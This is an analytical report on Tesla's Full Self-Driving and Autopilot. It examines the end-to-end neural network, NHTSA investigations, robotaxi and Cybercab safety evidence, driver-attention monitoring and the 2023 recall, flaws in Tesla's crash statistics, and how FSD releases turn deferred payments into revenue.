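A well-known weakness of the technique is that good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their clips contain few examples of recovering from errors. A small error can put the car in a position that the training data hardly covers, where a larger error becomes likely. Developers can add clips of recoveries or use reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in simulation, receives a score and adjusts its weights to raise it. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the improvements in version 14. Tesla's engineers therefore still shape the driving by choosing the clips and how the software is scored.

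### Why a fault is harder to trace

In 2022 Tesla stopped its cars from rolling through stop signs by disabling one function with seven written conditions. An end-to-end network has no such function to disable, because the behaviour depends on a huge number of weights that also affect everything else the car does. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network that copies them will do the same unless Tesla selects clips in which drivers stop fully or penalises rolling stops in training.

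Retraining the network to fix one fault can therefore cause another. Software engineers call it a regression when an update makes something worse. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA noted that the term appears frequently in the company's internal documents and asked how Tesla defines and measures it.

Engineers can still test whether a fault has gone, but this takes a lot of driving. If the old version ran a red light once in 100,000 crossings, they would need about 300,000 crossings without an error to be 95% confident that the new version does so less often.

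The old software was only partly transparent. Nobody could keep track of all 300,000 lines of code, and the false braking of October 2021 came from networks that reported wrong speeds, not from a bad rule. The end-to-end network can also handle situations that no engineer thought to write a rule for. But a regulator could once ask Tesla which conditions had to hold before a car rolled through a stop sign and get a list, whereas the best available answer now is a statistic.

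### The rest of the trip

Version 12 at first used the neural network only on city streets, while the older software still handled highways. Tesla extended the network to highways in the later 12.5 releases, in autumn 2024. With version 13, at the end of November 2024, a driver could start FSD while the car was parked, and the software would reverse out of the space if necessary. Version 14, in October 2025, let the driver choose whether to end the trip in a car park, on the street, in a driveway or at the kerb.

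In version 14, drivers also choose a profile for the general style of driving instead of setting a maximum speed. Later that October, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile. NHTSA contacted Tesla about it. The software decides how fast to go under each profile, so a driver who wants to stay within the speed limit has to notice when the car exceeds it.

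Version 15 began reaching some American customers on 21 November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the car slows down when it detects a speed camera, which suggests that it sometimes exceeds the limit elsewhere. The driver can cancel the slowdown with the accelerator, and after two cancellations at the same camera, the car no longer slows there. The release also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles.

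Until September 2026, the driver decided when to switch FSD on. Version 14.3.9 can switch it on by itself, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026). It may do so when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking may not be enough, when it detects that the driver is heavily distracted, or when the driver seems to have turned FSD off by accident. Emergency braking mostly brakes in a straight line, whereas this feature can also steer and accelerate, for instance towards the shoulder. Afterwards it should alert the driver and ask them to take over.

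FSD depends on an attentive driver, but here it engages because the driver isn't paying attention. There is still a good case for this, because when a driver is reaching into the back seat, software that steers around an obstacle is better than nobody driving.

Teslarati notes that Tesla has not explained how it will handle false alarms, in which the software wrongly takes over from the driver. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla counts one major collision per 2.03 million miles when people drive its cars manually with the safety features on. If the software wrongly took over once per million miles, it would do so about twice as often as those drivers have a major collision. Most false alarms would have to be harmless for the feature to be worth having.

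### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations, PE25012, began in October 2025 with 58 incidents, none of them fatal. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) sorts most of them by what the car did. Some reports appear in more than one row of the table. The crash reports come from the Standing General Order.

| What the car did | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
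|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turning lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

At least some of the cars that ran red lights had stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but the agency doesn't say how. If the fix was specific to that junction, the network might still make the same mistake at similar ones.

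Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that they must be ready to intervene, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). NHTSA is asking whether drivers can do so, or whether some manoeuvres come so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision".

Whether an attentive driver can step in soon enough probably depends on which of the two main faults occurs. A car that pulls away from a red light at 0.2 g covers about 7 feet in the first second and a half, so a driver who is watching can usually brake before it reaches the crossing traffic. Keeping watch after the car has stopped correctly is harder than braking in time. A car that swings into an oncoming lane at 45 mph covers 99 feet in the same second and a half, and even an attentive driver may be too late.

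By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints had risen by 41% in two months, from 44 to 62, though publicity about the investigation may account for much of the increase. Ott made the increase look smaller by comparing the 62 complaints with all 58 earlier incidents, 14 of which were not complaints. For each crash, the agency asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view on whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome.

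Tesla was slow to answer. In January 2026 it told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand, according to an extension memo from NHTSA (2026). Tesla said that the search returned many unrelated items, so the figure isn't a count of violations. NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its accounts of the crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). That is the latest published step, and the case is still a preliminary evaluation.

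Version 15 also changes what drivers can see of the software's intentions, which NHTSA is asking about. The old display drew the cars, lanes and objects that the software had detected. The new one, Tesla Reality View, is a realistic video generated by the driving network, with arrows for the turns it plans to make. The arrows could give a driver earlier notice of a wrong turn. But the old display let a driver check whether the software had detected a pedestrian. A pedestrian in the generated video is weaker evidence that the car will brake, unless Tesla can show that the car brakes for pedestrians who appear in the video.

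### Cameras without radar

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog and glare, but it captures little detail, and a bridge or metal sign can set off a false alarm. Tesla argues that people drive by sight, and that when two kinds of sensor disagree, the software can't reliably determine which is right. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so that one sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses.

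A system that relies only on cameras must detect when their view is poor, so Tesla developed software that does this and warns the driver. In October 2024, after four reports, NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes one of the crashes, in which a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in November 2023. That was before the wide release of version 12, so the end-to-end network can't have caused the crash.

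Tesla reported that death to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes then under investigation. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency suspects there are more, because Tesla could not identify such crashes consistently with the gaps in its data.

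On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 questions. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of driving by camera. The document isn't public, and despite its suggestive title it may describe a handful of test drives or an argument that Tesla had good reason to reject.

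NHTSA also asked why Tesla, in a 2024 update, changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what studies Tesla had done. Tesla may have wanted to stop annoying drivers with false alarms, which can teach people to ignore real ones. But a driver who is looking at a foggy road, as Tesla instructs, is more likely to hear a chime than to notice a yellow message.

The agency also asked whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk were accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla claimed that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions.

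Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had solved glare with "direct photon counting", which seems to mean that the network works from the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. Raw readings preserve more detail in very bright and very dark areas, so they could well help with glare. They would help less in thick fog, where little light from the car ahead reaches the camera. In March NHTSA did not know which cars had the update.

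Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the nine crashes and "Radar Saves Us". The agency has not published a conclusion. If the fault lies in the cameras, Tesla may not be able to fix it with an over-the-air update.

### What a supervised record leaves out

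Tesla claims that FSD is nine times safer than a human driver. Over 12 months it counted one major collision per 6.01 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. FSD is about three times safer than people driving Teslas manually with the safety features on, by Tesla's figures. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that nobody independent has audited these numbers.

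Even if these figures are right, they are for software and a human driver working together. Suppose drivers catch a share *v* of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision. Without them, the software would go 6.01 × (1 − *v*) million miles between major collisions. If drivers catch half the errors, that is about 3 million miles, still far better than the average American driver. If they catch 90%, it is about 600,000 miles, slightly worse than average. If they catch 99%, it is about 60,000 miles.

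So the same record could come from software that is ready to drive alone or from software that is far from ready. Tesla could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often drivers take over to prevent a crash.

Tesla says that version 15 improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but it doesn't define a critical intervention or say what it compared. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, went further and called version 15 "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". If that applied to major collisions, version 15 would have one per 150 million miles. American drivers have fatal crashes more often than that. To support such a rate with 95% confidence, Tesla would need about 450 million miles without a major collision. A million cars could cover that distance fairly quickly, at 450 miles each, but in late November only the first wave of customers had the software.

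### Taxis in Texas and Florida

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, using Model Ys to carry invited riders. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could make the car stop, but had no pedals. Riders' videos soon showed cars speeding, entering the wrong lane and letting people out in junctions. NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch.

In January 2026 Tesla began running some of the Austin cars with no employee inside. It started similar services in Dallas and Houston in April, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver.

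This is a Level 4 service because nobody is in the car to take over. Tesla openly took on the job of watching the road, so this is not autonomy creep.

Evidence on its safety is thin. In January Electrek estimated that the fleet had had one crash per 55,000 miles, against about one per 200,000 for human drivers, including crashes not reported to the police. Companies must report even minor contact between a robotaxi and another object, so the comparison is probably unfair to Tesla. But for nearly all of those miles, an employee was on board to prevent crashes.

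By October, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor. By Tesla's own figure, average American drivers would have about five major collisions over that distance. If the robotaxis had none, that would be decent evidence that they do better, though their routes may be easier than average. But 3.3 million miles is far too little to judge the risk of death. By the rule of three, even no deaths over that distance would be compatible with a death rate about 80 times the American average.

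### A car without a brake pedal

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin with 45 Cybercabs, two-seaters that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. By 21 October Texas had authorised 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys for driverless operation.

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day of the launch. The agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). For example, a rule on how a brake pedal must work might not apply to a car without one, or it might assume that every car has one. If it assumes that, Tesla needed an exemption, and the usual kind covers only 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency has demanded an explanation from Tesla under oath, according to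 UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). The audit concerns the car's equipment, so passing it would not show that the software drives well.

A second open question is whether the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, as a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September alleges. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos. This is very little evidence, but a passenger in a Cybercab, unlike the owner of a Model Y, can't brake when the software misses a school sign. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

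NHTSA estimates that Tesla's Robotaxi fleet has about 1,000 vehicles, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The visibility investigation covers more than 3,000 times as many privately owned Teslas.

### Customers' cars and older computers

Those private cars all still need a driver who watches the road. Tesla has blurred the difference between them and driverless taxis in its advertising, for instance by writing that for $99 a month "your Tesla becomes your own @Robotaxi under your supervision". In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that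 FSD was active.

Tesla keeps changing its estimate of when customers' cars will drive unsupervised. In April 2026 Musk said that customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD in the fourth quarter. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said that the first customer cars could join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

Many Teslas will never qualify for unsupervised driving. Tesla announced in 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. In 2019 it began fitting a computer called Hardware 3, and in 2023 it began switching to Hardware 4, or AI4. In April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with Hardware 3 could not drive unsupervised.

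Musk explained why at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, as Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports. Hardware 3 has about one-eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move in and out of memory each second. Tesla had expected a threefold difference, and Musk blamed a bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed. The computer has to reread the network's weights as new images arrive, so at the same frame rate, a chip with an eighth of the bandwidth can run a network roughly an eighth of the size.

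In June 2026 Tesla gave these older cars a reduced version of the software, version 14 Lite, two months after Musk had said they would never drive themselves. The update added parking, reversing and the speed profiles. Tesla's engineers made it by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce what a larger one does.

Musk now says that AI4 is "enough to solve superhuman driving" and that the next computer, AI5, will go into Tesla's humanoid robots instead of its cars. The driverless Model Ys are better evidence that AI4 is enough than Tesla ever had for Hardware 3, but they operate in limited areas, and Tesla plans a 2027 version of AI4 with twice the memory. Musk also promised that people who had bought FSD for a Hardware 3 car could transfer it to a new car and get a discount, but he didn't give the size of the discount, a start date or eligibility rules.

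## How the car checks that the driver is watching

Private owners must supervise every Tesla driving feature they can use on the road. A car cannot measure attention directly, so the two usual checks infer it from force on the steering wheel and from camera images of the driver. Tesla has changed its checks several times since 2015, tightening them under pressure from regulators and loosening them as it grew more confident in its software.

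### Force on the wheel

For most of Autopilot's history, Tesla relied on a sensor in the steering system that measures torque, the twisting force the driver's hands apply to the wheel. If the sensor detects no torque for a certain time, the car asks the driver to turn the wheel slightly.

The sensor makes mistakes in both directions. A driver who rests a hand lightly on the wheel on a straight road may apply too little force to register, while one who grips the wheel and reads a text message passes as attentive. At Williston in 2016, the car registered the driver's hands for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. This strongly suggests he was barely steering, but it doesn't show when he was looking at the road.

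The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied the warnings in 2024. Fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers who get that many unnecessary warnings can easily learn to nudge the wheel without thinking about the road.

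### A camera on the driver

A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring whether the driver is doing the remaining job, which is watching the road. Software uses the image to estimate which way the head is turned and, if the light is good enough, where the eyes are pointing. It can detect a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone.

The camera works badly when it has no clear view of the driver's eyes, and it can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road has noticed what is there. It also doesn't show whether the driver's hands are ready to steer, unless the software checks for that separately, as the Dutch version of FSD does.

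Tesla began monitoring drivers with a camera only after other carmakers were already using cameras to supervise hands-free driving. It had earlier turned down its own engineers' proposals for eye tracking.

### From a warning to a lockout

Carmakers use a series of warnings because drivers miss quiet ones and resent loud ones that turn out to be false. A Tesla first shows a message on the screen, then sounds chimes. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down and Autosteer becomes unavailable for the rest of the trip. Tesla introduced that lockout in September 2016, four months after the Williston crash.

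NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes a longer penalty that Tesla added in December 2023. A driver can get a strike for letting a warning escalate or triggering warnings too often. Three strikes produce a "strikeout", which switches Autopilot off. After three or five strikeouts (nine or fifteen strikes), depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver loses Autopilot for a week.

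The wait before the first warning probably matters more than the penalty at the end. Suppose an obstacle comes into view *T* seconds before impact, a driver needs *r* seconds to respond to a warning, and the car gives the warning after *W* seconds of inattention. If the obstacle is equally likely to appear at any moment during that wait, the chance that the warning comes early enough is:

(*T* − *r*) / *W*, up to a maximum of 1

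If an obstacle is visible for five seconds and the driver needs two to react, a system that waits 15 seconds before warning a driver who has looked away has a 20% chance of warning them in time. A five-second wait raises the chance to 60%, and a three-second wait would always be short enough. The calculation assumes that the driver would not have looked up without the warning. It also leaves out the extra warnings that drivers would get with a short wait whenever they took a long look at a mirror or a side road.

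### What drivers do once the system is on

Several studies have recorded drivers in ordinary traffic. The best known on Tesla, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), followed 16 owners driving their cars on free-flowing highways. It tracked where they looked and how they held the wheel before, during and after each use of Autopilot. Immediately after switching it on, drivers looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%.

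Sixteen owners are a small sample, and drivers choose when to switch Autopilot on. Some may switch it on because they already want to look at something else, so the system may not cause all of the distraction. But the distraction increased right after they switched it on, so it can't be the result of a long, boring drive.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, the same team modelled where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off, using 290 cases in non-critical situations. The team wanted a quantitative reference for how automation changes where people look, and argued that the effect of inattention on safety can't be worked out without one. Glance research is limited as evidence about safety, since a glance at the dashboard on an empty highway may do no harm.

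Drivers seem to disengage more as they get used to a system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers with a Level 2 system handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel more often as the weeks went by. A study published by IIHS in 2024 also found that drivers using Volvo's system did more things unrelated to driving when it was on.

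Drivers also need information when the automation stops. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when a system switched itself off, drivers took shorter glances at the road and kept looking back and forth between it and the instrument display, probably to find out what had happened. A warning that appears only on a screen can therefore draw the driver's eyes from the road at a bad moment.

IIHS turned this kind of research into ratings in March 2024. It wanted systems to monitor both eyes and hands, escalate their warnings quickly and require the driver's consent for each lane change, which Tesla had made optional in 2019. Of 14 systems from various carmakers, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Autopilot and FSD. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 changes, and its ratings measure design, not crashes.

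### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

Crashes provide the strongest evidence that Tesla's check was too weak. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024.

By then it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot not being on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 fell into three groups:

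| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car drifted off the road | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 crashes in the group, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and less than two seconds in only eight.

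In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path, as Teslas had done at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the Warrenton crash.

The agency also noted that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for attention. A driver could therefore pass the check without watching the road, so ignored warnings were only part of the problem.

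The accidental switch-offs show a different problem with using the wheel as a test. Tesla drivers had to apply some force to the wheel to prove they were there, but too much force turned Autosteer off and left the cruise control on. The car then kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, the impact came less than five seconds after Autosteer turned off. Competing systems it tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

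It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that did so much and was so easy to engage. This is compatible with the poor ratings IIHS gave most of the industry. A weak check is less dangerous in a car that often needs its driver's help, because the driver gets regular reminders to pay attention.

An analysis of crashes can't show how often attentive drivers prevented one, and NHTSA did not calculate a crash rate. A hazard is also easier to spot in a recording when the viewer already knows where the car will hit it. Even without a crash rate, though, we can conclude that a driver who fails to react to a visible lorry for five seconds wasn't supervising, and that the car should have detected this.

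### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built with Autosteer for the American market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also says that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the case.

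The remedy was an over-the-air update with five parts:

1. Drivers could choose to engage Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, steering by accident switches off the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably.
2. The car checked attention more strictly when it approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. It checked more closely in the moments after the driver engaged Autopilot.
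4. Drivers who repeatedly struck out lost Autopilot for a week.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

The second part is a compromise on where Autosteer should work. Tesla wrote in the same filing that it had designed the feature for controlled-access highways. It could have confined Autosteer to those highways, as the NTSB had asked in 2017, but chose to watch the driver more closely on other roads. Tesla assured owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that the recall would not disable the feature.

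Over-the-air delivery made the recall quick and nearly complete. Tesla had updated 1.82 million of the cars by the first report in May 2024 and 2,007,492, or almost 99%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA closed EA22-002 and, on the same day, opened RQ24-009, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed accidental switch-offs.

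Twenty crashes in a little over four months is about five a month, compared with roughly 17 a month for the same three groups in the year to August 2023. The drop looks encouraging for Tesla but is hard to interpret, because the later count was preliminary, crash reports arrive late and many cars did not have the update at first. A proper comparison also requires the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures.

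The agency had more specific doubts about the design. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. In preliminary tests where the cabin camera had no clear view, NHTSA's test centre found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Tesla had also already changed the sensitivity of the closer check that follows engagement. NHTSA wanted to know why, since an overnight update can also weaken a remedy.

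The inquiry was still open in late May 2026, more than two years later. Its definition of the system under investigation excludes FSD, where Tesla was loosening its checks on drivers.

### Looser checks in FSD

In 2023 Musk promised that the demands for force on the wheel would be "gradually reduced, proportionate to improved safety". With version 12.4 of FSD, in mid-2024, the cabin camera became the main check. The car no longer required force on the wheel as long as the camera had a good view of the driver and the driver was looking ahead.

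The switch to the camera let drivers take their hands off the wheel for longer, which adds a little time to any emergency manoeuvre. But the camera measures attention more directly, and the IIHS figures suggest that many of the old warnings went to people who were already holding the wheel. The switch would have been a clear improvement if Tesla had changed only the sensor and kept a strict limit on looking away.

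Tesla then relaxed the limit too. At the shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", and called this the "killer app". He expected to allow it within a month or two, after a close look at the safety statistics. Later that year he said that FSD would allow phone use depending on the surrounding traffic. A Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2026) found that six months after the meeting, Tesla hadn't formally approved texting and still required active supervision on its website.

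Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* reports that version 14.3.3, in May 2026, gave drivers far fewer warnings for looking away, and that Musk confirmed the change was deliberate. The site's own tests had found the car less likely to warn drivers for using a phone, and it noted that many states ban drivers from handling one at all.

The same release added a counter that rewards drivers for using FSD consistently without intervening. This gives them a small reason to hesitate before taking over, which Tesla needs them to do promptly. In November, version 15 went further by making the check more lenient in the faster driving profiles, although a car travels farther during each glance away at higher speed.

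One can reasonably argue for leniency in slow traffic, because a car at 5 mph travels about 15 feet during a two-second glance, compared with more than 200 feet at 70 mph. But a driver who gets used to reading messages in a traffic jam has to stop reading when the road clears, and the car has to detect promptly if they don't.

### Do safer cars need fewer warnings?

The argument in Musk's promise is that an inattentive driver causes less harm if the software makes fewer mistakes, so Tesla can relax the checks without making anyone less safe. Teslarati adds that drivers will leave the system on more often if it irritates them less.

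Suppose the software makes 10 errors per million miles that would each cause a crash unless the driver stepped in. If drivers catch 95% of them, there are 0.5 crashes per million miles. An update that halves the errors to five lowers the rate to 0.25. But if looser checks then reduce the share that drivers catch from 95% to 90%, the rate returns to 0.5, cancelling the improvement from the update.

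The argument can therefore be right, but only if Tesla knows how often the software makes errors and how often drivers catch them. Its published crash rates combine the two. If the crash record is good because monitoring keeps drivers alert, relaxing the monitoring would remove the cause of the good record.

Tesla could test the effect directly by sending the looser check to half of a random group of cars and the old one to the rest, then comparing how quickly drivers respond when they have to take over. With millions of connected cars, this would be fairly cheap, and Tesla would not need crashes to get a result. Tesla has not published such a test.

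### How Tesla counts its crashes

Tesla has published figures for miles per crash. From July 2025, its executives claimed that a car on FSD was 10 times safer than a human driver. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and 10 of them called the result misleading marketing.

The largest error was in the definition of a crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off for its own cars, but for the average driver it used federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, which are much more common. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage shrank from 10 times to about three.

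Even the figure of three is too generous, as Benedetti warned. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more equipment that prevents crashes. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while federal reporting rules go back 30 seconds. The shorter window can miss relevant crashes. Of the 55 crashes in NHTSA's sample of accidental Autosteer switch-offs, 12 happened five seconds or more after the driver had overridden the steering.

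In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures and claimed that FSD was seven times safer, but it kept the mismatched definitions. If the same factor of three applied, FSD would be a little over twice as safe. By late 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times.

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, adjusted Tesla's older figures for road type and driver age. Most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over manually driven Teslas disappeared, because owners used it mainly on highways and Tesla drivers were not typical in age.

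Tesla's newer figures show how strong this effect can be. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites Tesla's baselines for the average driver as one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles on other roads. Tesla's overall average of 660,000 miles then implies that about 35% of the miles are driven on highways. A system that had no effect on safety but did 80% of its driving on highways would go about 1.08 million miles between major collisions and look 1.6 times safer than average.

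Koopman doubts the baselines. NHTSA puts the death rate on rural roads at 1.92 times the urban rate, while Tesla reports collisions as almost three times as common off the highway as on it. He multiplies the two to get a discrepancy of 5.7, large enough to outweigh any benefit of FSD. This seems too harsh, because one figure measures deaths and the other collisions, and city streets can have more collisions even if rural roads have more deaths. His suggestion that Tesla may not count some dangerous rural roads as highways is more plausible, but Tesla hasn't published enough to check it.

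The most useful comparison is with Tesla's own figure for people driving its cars manually with the safety features on, because it largely removes differences in age and equipment. FSD does about three times better than that figure. Road type could explain the whole gap only if drivers used FSD exclusively on highways and drove manually everywhere else, so something else must contribute. The software may well contribute, and so may drivers turning FSD off when traffic gets complicated, as research on similar systems has found. Koopman calculates that 6.4 billion miles across some 2.9 million cars is only about 2,200 miles per car, few enough that drivers could be choosing FSD mainly for easy trips.

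*Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* reports that Goodall accepted FSD appeared to be doing fairly well "on the surface" but said he had very little faith in Tesla's numbers because of the company's past deceptions. Waymo, by contrast, compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road and publishes in peer-reviewed journals.

*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla also presented its figures to the Swedish and Dutch authorities. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey warned that such claims may shape how drivers use FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If they do, they work against the monitoring, because a driver who believes the car is nine times safer than a human has little reason to watch it.

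Outsiders can't easily correct the record. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified the three crashes in November from partly redacted federal records. Tesla's own crash data also has gaps, because a car can report a crash only if its antenna survives and it has a mobile signal.

But Tesla does have data on how much its drivers contribute. Former employees who labelled video for the company in Utah told Reuters that two screens in their office showed the miles between driver interventions. One said the number went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Two described clips in which the driver took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise a pedestrian in a crossing. Tesla's published statistics would count each of those drives as miles without a crash. Reuters did not see the videos,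 and the employees would have seen many mistakes because their job was to review them.

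## What Tesla earned from each new feature

Tesla sold Full Self-Driving for years before it had built most of it. In October 2016 it announced that every new car had the necessary hardware and began taking payment for the software. Buyers paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of highway features, and could add Full Self-Driving Capability for another $3,000. Tesla promoted the option with a video of a car driving itself, and warned on its website that the release depended on further validation and on regulators. For more than two years, buyers who paid the extra $3,000 received no features beyond those in Enhanced Autopilot.

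Early in 2019 Tesla moved Navigate on Autopilot, automatic lane changes and Summon into the FSD package, and soon made basic Autopilot standard. From then on, FSD buyers paid for both working features and a promise of city driving.

### How a release turns into revenue

Under American accounting rules, a company can't count a payment as revenue until it delivers what the customer paid for. Until then, the company records the money as deferred revenue, which is a liability because it still owes the customer something.

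Suppose a customer pays $40,000 for a car and $10,000 for FSD. Tesla estimates that the features already working are worth $4,000 and the promised ones $6,000. Two years later it releases a promised feature that it values at $1,500.

| Event | Cash received | Revenue counted | Still deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the car and FSD | $50,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 |
| Release of one promised feature | $0 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
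| Release of the rest | $0 | $4,500 | $0 |

If 200,000 customers had bought on these terms, the release in the second row would add $300 million to revenue in one quarter without any new sales. Nearly all of that would be pre-tax profit, because Tesla would already have recorded most of the cost of writing the software. The real accounts are more complicated because Tesla spreads part of the price over the years it maintains the software.

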